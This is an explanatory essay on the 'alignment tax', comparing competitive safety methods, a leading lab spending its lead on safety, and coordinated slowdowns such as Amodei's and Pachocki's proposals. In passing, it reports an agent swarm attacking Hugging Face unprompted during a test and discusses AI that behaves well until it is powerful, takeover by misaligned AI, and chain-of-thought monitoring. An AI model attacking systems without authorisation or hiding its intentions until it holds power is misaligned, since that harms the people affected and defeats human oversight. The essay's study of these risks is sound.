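A rising alignment tax might still be acceptable if the aligned AI becomes useful enough before it reaches its limit. Another participant in these discussions argued that it needs only to be much better than people at alignment research, since people could then hand it the rest of the problem. But a rival could have an unaligned AI working on capability at the same time, which may be easier, and the participant conceded that the aligned AI would have to arrive early enough to finish its work. Handing over the research therefore relaxes the demand for equal capability but again requires a lead. *Can we safely automate alignment research* similarly argues that the most frightening scenarios combine fast AI labour on capability with safety work that still depends on slow, scarce people.

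### Whether reliability can pay for itself

A stronger version of the view holds that the best safety methods have a tax below zero. According to *The case for a negative alignment tax*, some methods make systems so much more useful that even developers with no interest in safety would have to adopt them. Its main example is training on human ratings, which made GPT-4 less dangerous and far more useful than the raw model. It also cites OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that reasons at length before it answers and did about four times better on a test of how well models resist jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's restrictions). The essay attributes the gain to rewarding individual reasoning steps, but a commenter noted that OpenAI's public documents didn't confirm that it had trained o1 this way.

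The essay also reports a survey of more than a hundred alignment researchers, about 65% of whom disagreed that advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive. Another commenter observed that this statement is easy to reject, because a single piece of research that did both would refute it.

*Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* defines a tax as an investment that a company expects to help align very powerful AI but to hurt its finances over the next three to twelve months. A windfall is an investment that the company expects to help with both. Companies can choose only among the taxes and windfalls they know about, so the paper argues that discovering a profitable safety method can change their behaviour without making them care more about safety.

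A simple calculation shows when a customer would pay for robustness. Let *p* be the failure rate of an ordinary system, *q* the lower rate of a more robust one, and *L* the customer's loss from each failure. The robust system is worth up to

(p − q)L

more per task. Suppose an AI assistant deletes a company's records once in a million tasks, each deletion costs $1 million, and a better method reduces the rate to once in ten million. The improvement is worth 90 cents per task. If a task normally costs 50 cents to run, an overhead of 2x adds another 50 cents, and the customer still comes out 40 cents ahead.

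AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* expects reliability to become a commercial advantage in this way. It compares alignment to the design of the F-16 fighter, whose emphasis on low weight at first seemed naive to military leaders. AE Studio works on alignment, so it would benefit if the claim were true. The comparison is also weak because an air force can watch a fighter fly before buying it, while a customer can't easily see how an AI will behave in a situation that has never come up.

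The GPT-4 example also depends on a questionable comparison with the raw model, which a developer that ignored safety wouldn't sell. Such a developer would train the model to be helpful but not to refuse dangerous requests. A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* thought that this model would probably be more capable than the one that refuses. In that case the combined training is profitable, but the safety part still makes the model less capable. Another commenter argued more generally that alignment research can improve the average AI system without making a safe system any easier to build than the nearest dangerous one. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* goes further and argues that better understanding of AI will probably improve capabilities first, leaving alignment permanently behind.

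Profit can also bias a developer's judgement about which work is for safety. *What just happened?* says that people inside AI companies deceived themselves and others about their motives for work labelled as alignment. Strong sales are not evidence that a method prevents the failures that matter.

### Failures that buyers can see

Buyers can reward only the robustness they notice, so a market that rewarded reliability would push developers to fix obvious faults and leave the others alone. One critic of the negative-tax argument objected that training on human ratings teaches models to avoid actions that people can recognize as bad, but not harmful actions that look fine. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes the same limit for developers, who can find and fix a fault when a person can read a record of what the model did and judge it directly. If the system is smarter than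 that person, the fault may be too subtle to find.

The objection was stronger when language models mostly answered questions, because a user may never discover that an answer was wrong. But an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, can delete files or pay the wrong account. Its owner can see this damage without understanding the model's reasoning, and the cost of repairing it appears in the owner's financial records.

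Rare failures are still hard for a single customer to detect. A company that gives an agent 100,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a million tasks. But the supplier, with ten million tasks a day, would see about ten failures daily at that rate and about one at the lower rate. If customers report failures and the supplier or the press publishes them, buyers can tell the two systems apart within days.

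Agents have therefore made the commercial argument more convincing for accidents that happen often enough to count. The argument remains weak for a catastrophe with no smaller failures before it, such as one caused by a system that behaves well until it has the power to do otherwise. It is also weak when the harm falls on other people. A company worth $1 billion can't lose more than that, so it has little financial reason to prevent a disaster that would cost the rest of the world a thousand times as much.

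### Whether cheapness rules out the most robust methods

People who would rely on a lead have a more basic objection. If researchers drop every method that would slow a developer down, they may drop the only ones that are robust enough. Repeated checking and finer division of tasks both take more resources as they become more reliable, and nothing guarantees that a less demanding substitute exists. Shlegeris once estimated a chance of about 30% that, before AI reaches human level, researchers would find a scheme that clearly solves most of the problems with existing ones, so a plan that works only if they do needs a backup.

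*Alignment Might Never Be Solved, By Humans or AI* considers an extreme case, in which a superintelligent AI has to pass its values on to its successors and wants them to last a billion years. If it replaced itself once a year, with even a one-in-a-billion chance of failure each time, its values would have only a 37% chance of surviving. Getting the risk low enough could take enormous resources, which the AI can spare only if it has no superintelligent rivals. Human developers face the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because competition takes away the resources that robustness requires.

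A competitive method that is only partly robust could increase the danger. A commenter on *Prize for probable problems* worried that iterated amplification might look safe enough to tempt governments and companies into deploying it, even if they would have refused to deploy an obviously dangerous system. Policymakers with a war to win or an economic competitor to beat might dismiss its remaining problems as esoteric.

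Supporters of efficient methods can answer that efficiency also helps a project with a lead. If each round of checking takes three months, a six-month lead leaves time for two rounds, but if researchers cut each round to one month, it leaves time for six. They can also start with an inefficient method and improve it later. On this reading, efficiency is a target for the finished method, and an early version shouldn't be rejected for being slow. This is more sensible than discarding inefficient ideas at the start, though it concedes that somebody has to work on them first.

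Their other answer is that a method protects people only if developers use it. One alignment researcher described the job as helping developers make the best of whatever situation they are in, while admitting that the situation might be objectively unacceptable. If ten projects each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18%. An expensive method that removes 90% of a project's risk, but that only one project can afford, lowers that chance to about 17%. A cheap method that removes only half, but that nine projects adopt, lowers it to about 10.5%.

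The comparison changes if one careful project finishes far enough ahead to prevent the other nine from causing a catastrophe. Then only that project's risk counts, which is 0.2% with the costly method and 1% with the cheap one.

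## The view that a leading project should spend its lead on safety

A project with a long enough lead doesn't need a competitive alignment method, and it may be easier to get one careful developer in front than to slow down every developer in the world. But the careful project must be ahead by at least as long as its precautions take, and its managers must be willing to spend that time on safety rather than on getting further ahead.

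### How much longer a careful project takes

Yudkowsky's estimate of the extra time, in *Aligning adds time*, puts a minimum on the lead. If a project that cuts every corner needs *D* years, a careful one normally needs extra time *A*, where

A ≥ min(D/2, 2 years).

The minimum time that safety work adds is six months for a one-year project and two years for any project of four years or more. Suppose a project would take *D* years without safety work and *A* years longer with it. A rival that skips this work but starts *L* years later will finish after *D* + *L* years, so the careful project finishes first only if *L* is greater than *A*.

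Yudkowsky's reasons include several precautions that a careful team would probably have to take. It would let the AI improve only small parts of itself, and would do by hand some of the work that a careless rival leaves to its AI. It would build a second AI, trained on different data, to inspect the first. It would keep its code off rented cloud computers and examine each proposed improvement before using it. If something strange happened, the team would stop and look for the cause, while a careless team would try patches until the program seemed to work.

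Some of these precautions now exist. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and that it checks whether major new algorithms are safe and easy to monitor before using them in training. These examples support Yudkowsky's prediction about the kinds of work involved, but they don't show that the work adds 50%.

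Yudkowsky also considered why someone might disagree. Much of the extra work would be unnecessary if it were easy to specify a goal that is safe to give an unlimited superintelligence. Someone might also expect a sufficiently intelligent AI to do the work itself. Yudkowsky accepted that such an AI might solve a problem like computer vision without extra work from its makers, but he didn't think it would adopt their aims without that work, because a highly intelligent system can pursue almost any goal. Others might suspect that safety is expensive in other fields only because of bureaucracy. He answered that the premium for hospital equipment is probably still over 50% when bureaucracy is excluded.

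He thought most people would underestimate the delay. He recalled an experiment in which students' predictions of how a task would go in the average case and in the best case were indistinguishable, and the results were usually slightly worse than their worst case. A project that calculates the lead it needs from its own schedule will therefore probably underestimate it.

The required lead also depends on when the careful project starts to differ from the careless one. If the careful project can work as its rival does and save all its precautions for the last six months, the formula gives a required lead of only three months. Most of Yudkowsky's precautions affect the design much earlier, so he would apply the formula to a far longer period.

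### Which outcomes need a lead

In 2019 Dai compared five ways AI safety research might lead to a good future. He rated each on how large a capability advantage it requires over competing AI systems, and on whether it still works if safety measures make the AI less capable.

| What the AI does | Advantage needed | Can it give up capability for safety? | Needs strong global coordination? |
|---|---|---|---|
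| Takes over the world and runs it according to human values | High | Yes | No |
| Performs one decisive task, then waits for instructions | High | Yes | No |
| Serves its users and competes with all other AI systems | None | No | No |
| Improves people's lives while world powers hold back stronger AI | None | Yes | Yes |
| Helps a leading project with its research | Low | Some | No |

Christiano's aligned competitor, in the third row, needs no advantage but can't give up capability. Every other row allows the AI to give up at least some capability but requires either an advantage or strong global coordination. By these ratings, a developer needs a lead if its method reduces capability and it has no agreement with its rivals. The ratings are Dai's judgements, and a commenter disputed some of his other ratings.

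The length of lead a project needs depends on what its AI can do in that time. One task discussed for the AI in the second row was to upload 50 safety researchers and run them at 1,000 times normal speed, which would give each of them about 83 years of work in a month. Another was to disable the computers of every rival project. One participant doubted that disabling them would make the world much safer, because the project would have an extremely powerful AI that obeys human commands, many governments would want to take it, and the attack would have destabilized international politics.

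The research assistant in the last row requires less. A project that is slightly ahead extends its lead by using its AI to speed up its research or to earn money for more chips and staff. The same AI could do safety research, but that would leave it less time to extend the lead.

In another scenario, a government takes the lead. Advanced AI becomes too expensive for private companies, so a state builds it in a programme like Apollo. The programme gets far enough ahead to invest in long-term safety work, and it offers other countries access to its AI if they stop developing their own. The group that wrote this scenario considered such a large lead somewhat unlikely, and added that a country that got ahead could still use its advantage badly.

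### Spending a lead of a few months

*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes how a company could use a much shorter lead. It summarizes a rough draft by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and a co-author. In what they call Plan C, a responsible company leads and would accept a slowdown of several months, but a competitor will overtake it within one to twelve months. Plan D is worse because the leading company may keep training more capable systems regardless of what its safety team advises.

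In Plan C, the company keeps improving its AI until the AI is capable enough to take over both AI research and technical safety work, if people could trust it. The company then stops increasing the AI's general ability and spends most of its lead on making the AI trustworthy and better at safety research. After that, it lets the AI manage further development. The company saves some of the lead because the AI will also need time to build its successors safely.

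The company waits this long because a more capable AI can do more safety work in each month of the pause. If AI labour made the research ten times as fast, a six-month pause would produce 60 months of research at the ordinary speed. The gain is much smaller if people have to check the results. Suppose a fifth of the work still moves at human speed. Each month of ordinary research then takes

0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 months,

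and a six-month pause produces only about 21 months of research. Greenblatt and his co-author expect human understanding to become the main limit at about this point, so they see little benefit in making the AI more capable before handing over.

Waiting also adds risk. Until the pause, the company has to prevent an AI it doesn't trust from doing serious damage, and its precautions may fail before the AI is capable enough to take over the research. Greenblatt and his co-author accept some of this risk in Plan C to save time for the end. A company with a larger lead could also pause earlier.

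They write that a takeover by a misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C, and they don't claim that a few months would make AI safe. Whether the pause is still worthwhile depends on how quickly the chance of success rises with time. One participant in these debates considers this the central disagreement. If each month adds three percentage points, a six-month pause adds 18, and a company should take it. If safety requires three years of work and anything less achieves nothing, the company gives up its lead for no benefit. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth.

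A company can also use its AI to buy more time. The AI might demonstrate its own dangers to governments, or design ways for countries to check that others are keeping to an agreement. Greenblatt and his co-author list weapons research as another option, though they acknowledge it would be dangerous.

### A lead condition in company policy

Anthropic's formal policy on catastrophic risk now takes into account whether the company has a lead. The first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI. The commitment did not depend on what competitors did.

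Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced it with several conditional commitments. One applies when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic would then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and would delay development and deployment for as long as necessary, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The company's working test for "highly capable" is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

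Anthropic's second commitment is to match its competitors' precautions, or delay until it can, if every competitor that has such a model or will soon have one can make a strong argument for safety. Neither commitment requires a delay when a careless competitor is close behind or already ahead, which is when a less competitive method would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage.

Anthropic argues that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The company wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge That Was Supposedly the Whole Point* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually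 help anyone" and that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Futurism objected that Anthropic could still lead by example, since the politics of regulation might change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had broken promises that others had relied on, making future cooperation between companies and governments harder. A company that intends to spend its lead on safety needs others to believe that it will, so this loss of trust weakens the strategy even if Kaplan is right that an unconditional pause would not have helped.

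In a second post on the policy, Mowshowitz wrote that he saw nothing in it likely to bind Anthropic in any important way, because the company can change the policy whenever it likes. The lead condition also doesn't say how many months ahead counts as a "significant" lead, and Anthropic decides whether it has one. If the evidence about competitors is unclear, the commitment doesn't apply, so the company has little incentive to look for proof that it is ahead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

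### Whether seeking a lead speeds up the race

To gain a lead it can spend on safety, a careful company has to build powerful AI quickly. Holden Karnofsky's *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* lists four ways to reduce the risk from misaligned AI: alignment research, standards and monitoring, "successful-but-careful AI projects", and information security. He describes the careful projects as highly controversial and notes that many of his readers seem to assume they do more harm than good.

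One worry is that competing for a lead may take away more preparation time than the lead provides. Suppose dangerous AI would have arrived in ten years, but a careful company joins the competition, its discoveries and products encourage others to spend more, and the date moves forward to eight years. The company finishes six months ahead of its rivals and spends all six on safety. Everyone has lost 24 months of preparation in exchange for six months of work at the end, which is worthwhile only if each of those six months produces at least four times as much useful safety research as an ordinary month. If the company had only an even chance of getting the lead, each month would have to produce at least eight times as much.

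That is possible, because researchers would have the dangerous systems to study and AI to help them. The 21 months of research in the earlier example would still fall slightly short of the 24 months that everyone lost. And nobody recovers the lost time if the company fails to get ahead or decides not to stop.

The calculation looks much better if the race would have been almost as fast without the company. If the company moves the date forward by only two months, its six-month lead easily makes up for the loss. This reply is more convincing for a company that joins a crowded field than for one whose success attracts new competitors and investors. Companies can also make it more easily once a race is under way, including those that helped start it.

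### Whether the leader knows it leads

A company can see its competitors' released products but not the models they are still testing, so it has to estimate its lead. Suppose it thinks its lead is between one and twelve months, with every length equally likely. If it pauses for four months, there is a 27% chance that a competitor overtakes it before it resumes, and if it pauses for six months, the chance is 45%. A company that wants to keep this risk below 10% can pause for only about two months, even though its expected lead is six and a half months.

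But the company can pause without fixing the length in advance, watch its rivals and resume if they come close, which is roughly what Anthropic's condition allows. This works well if safety research produces useful results gradually, but badly if the company has to stop halfway through a long programme whose early results are useless on their own. The company also needs to notice the rival in time. Greenblatt and his co-author suggest using AI to look for secret projects, which would help most where governments allow some form of inspection.

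### Whether a careful project can get in front

If careful work takes longer, careless projects should tend to be ahead. If two projects start from the same point and the careless one needs two years to finish, the careful one needs at least three by Yudkowsky's estimate. To finish first, the careful project would have to work more than one and a half times as fast, perhaps by having more chips or better researchers.

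The leading project could also put off its most demanding precautions until the end, as in Plan C. But its managers would then have to stop after years of trying to move as fast as possible, just when their AI was becoming most valuable. Greenblatt and his co-author assume that even a responsible leader would be biased towards continuing. They expect real companies to behave much less reasonably than their plan recommends, and to increase their AI's capability too quickly.

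A supporter of careful projects can answer that some project will lead anyway, and that a leader with some willingness to stop is better than one with none. This is a good reason to want careful people in charge of whichever project is ahead, but a weaker reason to found another, because the new project might become less careful as it tries to catch up.

### Theft and imitation

A project keeps its lead only as long as rivals have to do the work themselves. If a project is twelve months ahead but a competitor can steal its model and put it to use within one month, its effective lead is one month. The competitor may not need to steal the model, because it can distill many of the model's skills from its answers. A leader can reduce this danger by keeping its best models private, but it then gives up income that would help it stay ahead.

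Using a lead therefore requires good security. According to Mathur, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems during 2026, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, considered this number representative of what AI was finding across the industry. The repairs are encouraging, but a determined thief might have found many of these problems before they were fixed.

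Poor security can reduce how much of its lead a project gives up by slowing down early. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* considers a case in which Chinese developers make slow progress on their own and advance mainly through leaked American models and algorithms. If the American leader slows down, there is less for them to copy, so they slow down too. The leader might then do best to move only as fast as China would by itself, which gives both sides more time before AI becomes dangerous. This works only while the follower depends on the leader, because a follower that already has everything it needs to continue would overtake a leader that paused.

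### What happens when the lead runs out

A leading company may use its lead to build an aligned AI, but rivals a few months behind could still build misaligned ones. If the alignment method barely reduces competitiveness, the leader can publish it and competitors will probably use it. Competitors who are racing hard will refuse a method that puts them at a large disadvantage, and Greenblatt and his co-author think these competitors will very likely lose control of their own AI.

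The leader would then have to stay ahead indefinitely, even though it is the only one devoting resources to safety, or else stop the others through regulation or by sabotaging their projects. Sabotage could start a war, and the two consider a version of it in which the company itself takes over the world. A careful company might be right to distrust its competitors, but the rest of the world would have little reason to trust a company with that much power.

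The leading company could also give up its lead, an option that Greenblatt and his co-author call self-immolation. It would stop improving its AI, put all its resources into safety, and offer its results to whichever company was in front. This would show governments that it takes the danger seriously, and it would no longer need to win. But the new leader might not use the results properly, and Greenblatt and his co-author think it quite unlikely that a chief executive would agree to fall behind. The new leader would also have rivals of its own, so it might not adopt a safety method that made it much less competitive.

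## The view that all projects must slow down together

A developer that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival, but the order may not change if every serious project slows down. Suppose the leading project would finish in 24 months and its closest rival in 27, and a robust alignment method would add 12 months to either project. If only the leader uses the method, it finishes after 36 months, nine months behind the rival. If both use it, they finish after 36 and 39 months, and the leader is still three months ahead.

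If all projects slowed down together, a method that added three years to each wouldn't put any of them behind. Developers could therefore use methods that are much too slow for a project relying on its own lead, such as many rounds of independent checking. The leader also wouldn't have to guess how far behind its rivals are.

Slowing all projects together works well only if the burden on each is about equal. Doubling the required computation might inconvenience a company with spare chips but ruin one without them. A shared slowdown also delays the benefits of AI for everyone, including patients waiting for a treatment that AI might help find.

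### From a request to a legislative plan

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter to the US government. They wrote that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. As Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories wanted to prepare for a slowdown, not to start one.

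People who disagree about what should come next signed that modest request. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Danny Sawyer of Google also signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one, though he thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. The number of signatures is therefore good evidence that people inside the companies want the option to slow down, but weaker evidence that they want to slow down now.

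Amodei did want to use it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test without being asked to. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the entire internet.

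He also explained why he had seen little point in a pause in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show the relevant faults. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

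Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators permanent access, similar to an employee's, to check whether the companies were keeping their promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The second step could conflict with competition law, and The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes the antitrust waiver he proposed to address this.

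In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed laws requiring companies to assess the risks of a new frontier model before they begin training it or using it internally. Existing practice focuses on release, which is too late if a model can do damage during a test. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, government agencies or licensed testers would examine each model on biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Mathur reports that regulators could block a model's release, training or internal use.

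Regulators could also stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. This comes closest to imposing the alignment tax on every developer, because a company that skipped the safety work couldn't continue. Amodei prefers such thresholds to limits on computation, but he hasn't proposed any values for them. He wants the rules to be mandatory because one careless company could endanger the public even if all the others were careful.

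### What a waiting period would do

Amodei's most specific proposal is that a company wait 60 to 90 days before it may use a significantly more capable model to help build its successors. The company could still use the model for safety work during the wait.

The effect depends on how much the new model speeds up research. Let *w* be the length of the wait and *s* the factor by which the new model makes capability research faster. During the wait, the company continues at its old speed and completes work that the new model would have done in *w*/*s*. If the successor takes longer than the wait to build, the wait therefore delays it by

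w(1 − 1/s).

The table assumes that the successor would take 180 days without the new model's help.

| Speed-up from the new model | Time to successor with no wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 90 days | 120 days | 135 days |
| 10x | 18 days | 72 days | 99 days |

The wait has the largest effect when AI suddenly makes research much faster, which is when people would find it hardest to keep up. But in every case the successor still arrives in less than the original 180 days. The figures support a criticism by Andrew Yoon, of the safety non-profit CivAI, that nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Common Dreams quotes him in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

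A regulator could lengthen the wait, which Amodei's plan allows. The regulator would also have to decide what counts as "significantly" more capable, or a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. Anthropic is experimenting with a wait of only 14 days. The formula implies that this would delay the successor by a week if the new model doubled the speed of research.

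### A limit based on perplexity

On 22 November, Pachocki proposed a different kind of common limit in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers would agree not to train models past a certain level until they had reached a specific safety milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to current chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. Once developers reached the agreed milestone, they would set the next limit.

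The level would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n.

Perplexity is *e* raised to the log-perplexity, and a lower score means better prediction. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another. Its log-perplexity is (0.69 + 2.08)/2 = 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, so on average it is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens.

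OpenAI measured its models on its internal code, which it had kept out of their training. The last two columns of the table convert its scores, assuming natural logarithms. The probabilities are geometric means.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | below 2.2 | above 45% |
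| Level at which Pachocki expects further major abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50–51% |

Small changes in the score have come with large changes in what the models can do. Pachocki reports that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems. But nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and he doesn't know what will appear at 0.7. Developers can therefore use the score to recognize when a model may have unfamiliar abilities, but not to work out which dangers to test for.

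A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on computation because it also accounts for better algorithms. If a developer learned to train an equally good model with half the computation, it could go on to train a much better model under a limit on computation, but not under a limit on perplexity. This matters to Pachocki because he thinks that, as soon as 2027, AI could produce a rush of discoveries about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. He doubts that alignment research would keep pace.

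The most serious weakness of a perplexity limit, which Pachocki concedes, is that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's capability without lowering its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz noted that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores, although almost three years of progress separate them. OpenAI made most of that progress after pretraining, by teaching its models to reason. A limit set in 2023 somewhat below GPT-4's score would have permitted nearly all of it. Pachocki wants to use other measurements as well, and these would have to cover reasoning and the ability to act.

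He also admits that scores from different companies are hard to compare, since each uses its own test data. The companies may also divide the same text into tokens differently. If a passage has 25 tokens and a model's log-perplexity is 0.8, the total is 20. Another company's model that predicts the passage equally well but divides it into 20 tokens scores 1.0. Microsoft avoided this problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data, divided into the same tokens, and reported 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggested that other companies might measure the information per byte of text, which doesn't depend on how they divide it.

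Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any task that people care about, and researchers at Google DeepMind have argued that a low score doesn't prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Finally, Pachocki concedes that nobody knows the lowest possible score. Some text is inherently unpredictable, so no model can reach zero. If the lowest possible score were 0.6, a fall from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove half of the avoidable error, and later gains would look smaller even if they mattered more.

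These problems make perplexity a poor basis for a limit on its own, but it is still useful as one of several warning signs. Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date for it. Anthropic has said it prefers to test capabilities directly, but Mowshowitz complained that the company hadn't named a concrete alternative.

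### A halt instead of a slower pace

MIRI, the institute that published Yudkowsky's criticism of iterated amplification, wants governments to halt progress toward superintelligence under an international agreement. It argues that nobody knows how to control an AI much smarter than people. An extra year or two may not change that, so MIRI wants the halt to last until researchers solve the problem.

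Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. An international halt that China joined and that others could verify would address the first reason. It would delay the benefits, but MIRI would accept that to avoid a catastrophe. Amodei and MIRI therefore disagree mainly about whether careful work during a slowdown can make superintelligence safe. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that such work couldn't.

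In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objected that Amodei hadn't explained why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or how it would find out if it can't. He wanted Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if all relevant parties took part. His answer would separate his fear of losing to China from his confidence in alignment research.

A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes further than Amodei does within the United States. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause the development of advanced AI until comprehensive federal rules are in place. MIRI's agreement would also have to cover other countries, because an American law can't stop a laboratory in China.

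Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argued against approving models one at a time. Regulators don't know how to determine reliably what a model might do in future, they said, so approval could give dangerous development official legitimacy. A law can make every company pay for the same tests, but the tests provide little protection if a dangerous model can pass them. A halt avoids this problem while it lasts, but governments would eventually need some test to decide when to end it.

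### Objections from Washington and Beijing

President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "Whoever wins AI wins," as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. If the first country to build very powerful AI gains a decisive advantage, even a small chance of falling behind China could outweigh the safety benefits of slowing down.

Amodei replies that the United States could keep its lead during a coordinated slowdown, especially if it keeps advanced chips from China and protects its models from theft. Supporters of a slowdown can also reply that a country gains nothing by finishing first if it then loses control of its AI. The strength of this second reply depends on how likely losing control is, and Trump has called fear of AI a "hoax".

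Trump also asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express answers with the economist George Stigler's argument that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had similarly accused Anthropic of using fear to shape regulation in its favour.

Some people who support regulation share this suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he didn't want the industry to regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down.

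The Chinese newspaper Global Times made the international version of the charge when it described Amodei's plan as an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". The charge has some basis, since the plan calls for China to cooperate on safety while the United States continues to restrict China's supply of chips. A common delay would also preserve a leader's three-month lead over its rival.

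A limit's design determines whether it protects the leader. If every company must work at half speed, followers stay behind for longer. If all of them must stop at the same capability level until they reach a safety milestone, the leader reaches that level first and waits while the others catch up. OpenAI would therefore lose some or all of any lead it had under Pachocki's limit, and it has already shown competitors where it stands by publishing its scores. Amodei's capability thresholds could have the same effect on Anthropic, while chip controls would have the opposite effect by holding Chinese companies back.

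The laws that the companies support are also evidence of their motives. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, which studies AI law, agreed with much of Amodei's November essay. But he said the only federal bill Anthropic had backed would have overridden some state AI laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei now says federal rules should set a minimum and states should be free to go further in most areas. If Anthropic supports a strong bill of that kind, it will be harder to argue that the company is acting out of self-interest.

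### Developers outside the agreement

If a capable developer stays outside an agreement to slow down, the members can't gain more extra time for safety work than their lead over that developer before it catches up. Suppose the members are nine months ahead and cut their speed in half while the outsider continues as before. The outsider catches up after 18 months. In that time the members make progress that would have taken nine months at their old speed, so they gain nine months for safety work. If they stop completely, they also gain nine months, because the outsider catches up in that time.

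An agreement among American companies therefore frees each one from worrying about an American competitor a few months behind, but they all still have to worry about losing their shared lead over the nearest outsider. According to Mathur, Amodei estimates that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. That is less than the year or two he hopes to gain, so his plan needs either China's participation or some way to slow China down.

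Chip controls might slow an outsider down. If the outsider in the example worked at three quarters of its former speed, it would take 36 months to catch members working at half speed, and the members would gain 18 months. But the controls may also make China less willing to join an agreement, which could prevent a longer slowdown later.

Even if China joined, each side would need to check that the other was complying. The New Indian Express compares this problem with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere but not underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them. Amodei cites the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet missiles, as a model for limiting AI's self-improvement. Satellites can count missiles, but from outside, a data centre training a more powerful model looks the same as one answering users' questions.

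Inspectors inside the companies could see the difference. OpenAI has joined Anthropic in promising embedded evaluators employee-like access, but Mowshowitz reports that neither has fully provided it, partly because of concerns about trade secrets. Rival governments would probably be even more reluctant to let inspectors in. A complete halt might be easier to verify than a speed limit, because inspectors would only have to check whether forbidden training was taking place. They would still need access to the data centres.

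### What exists in December 2026

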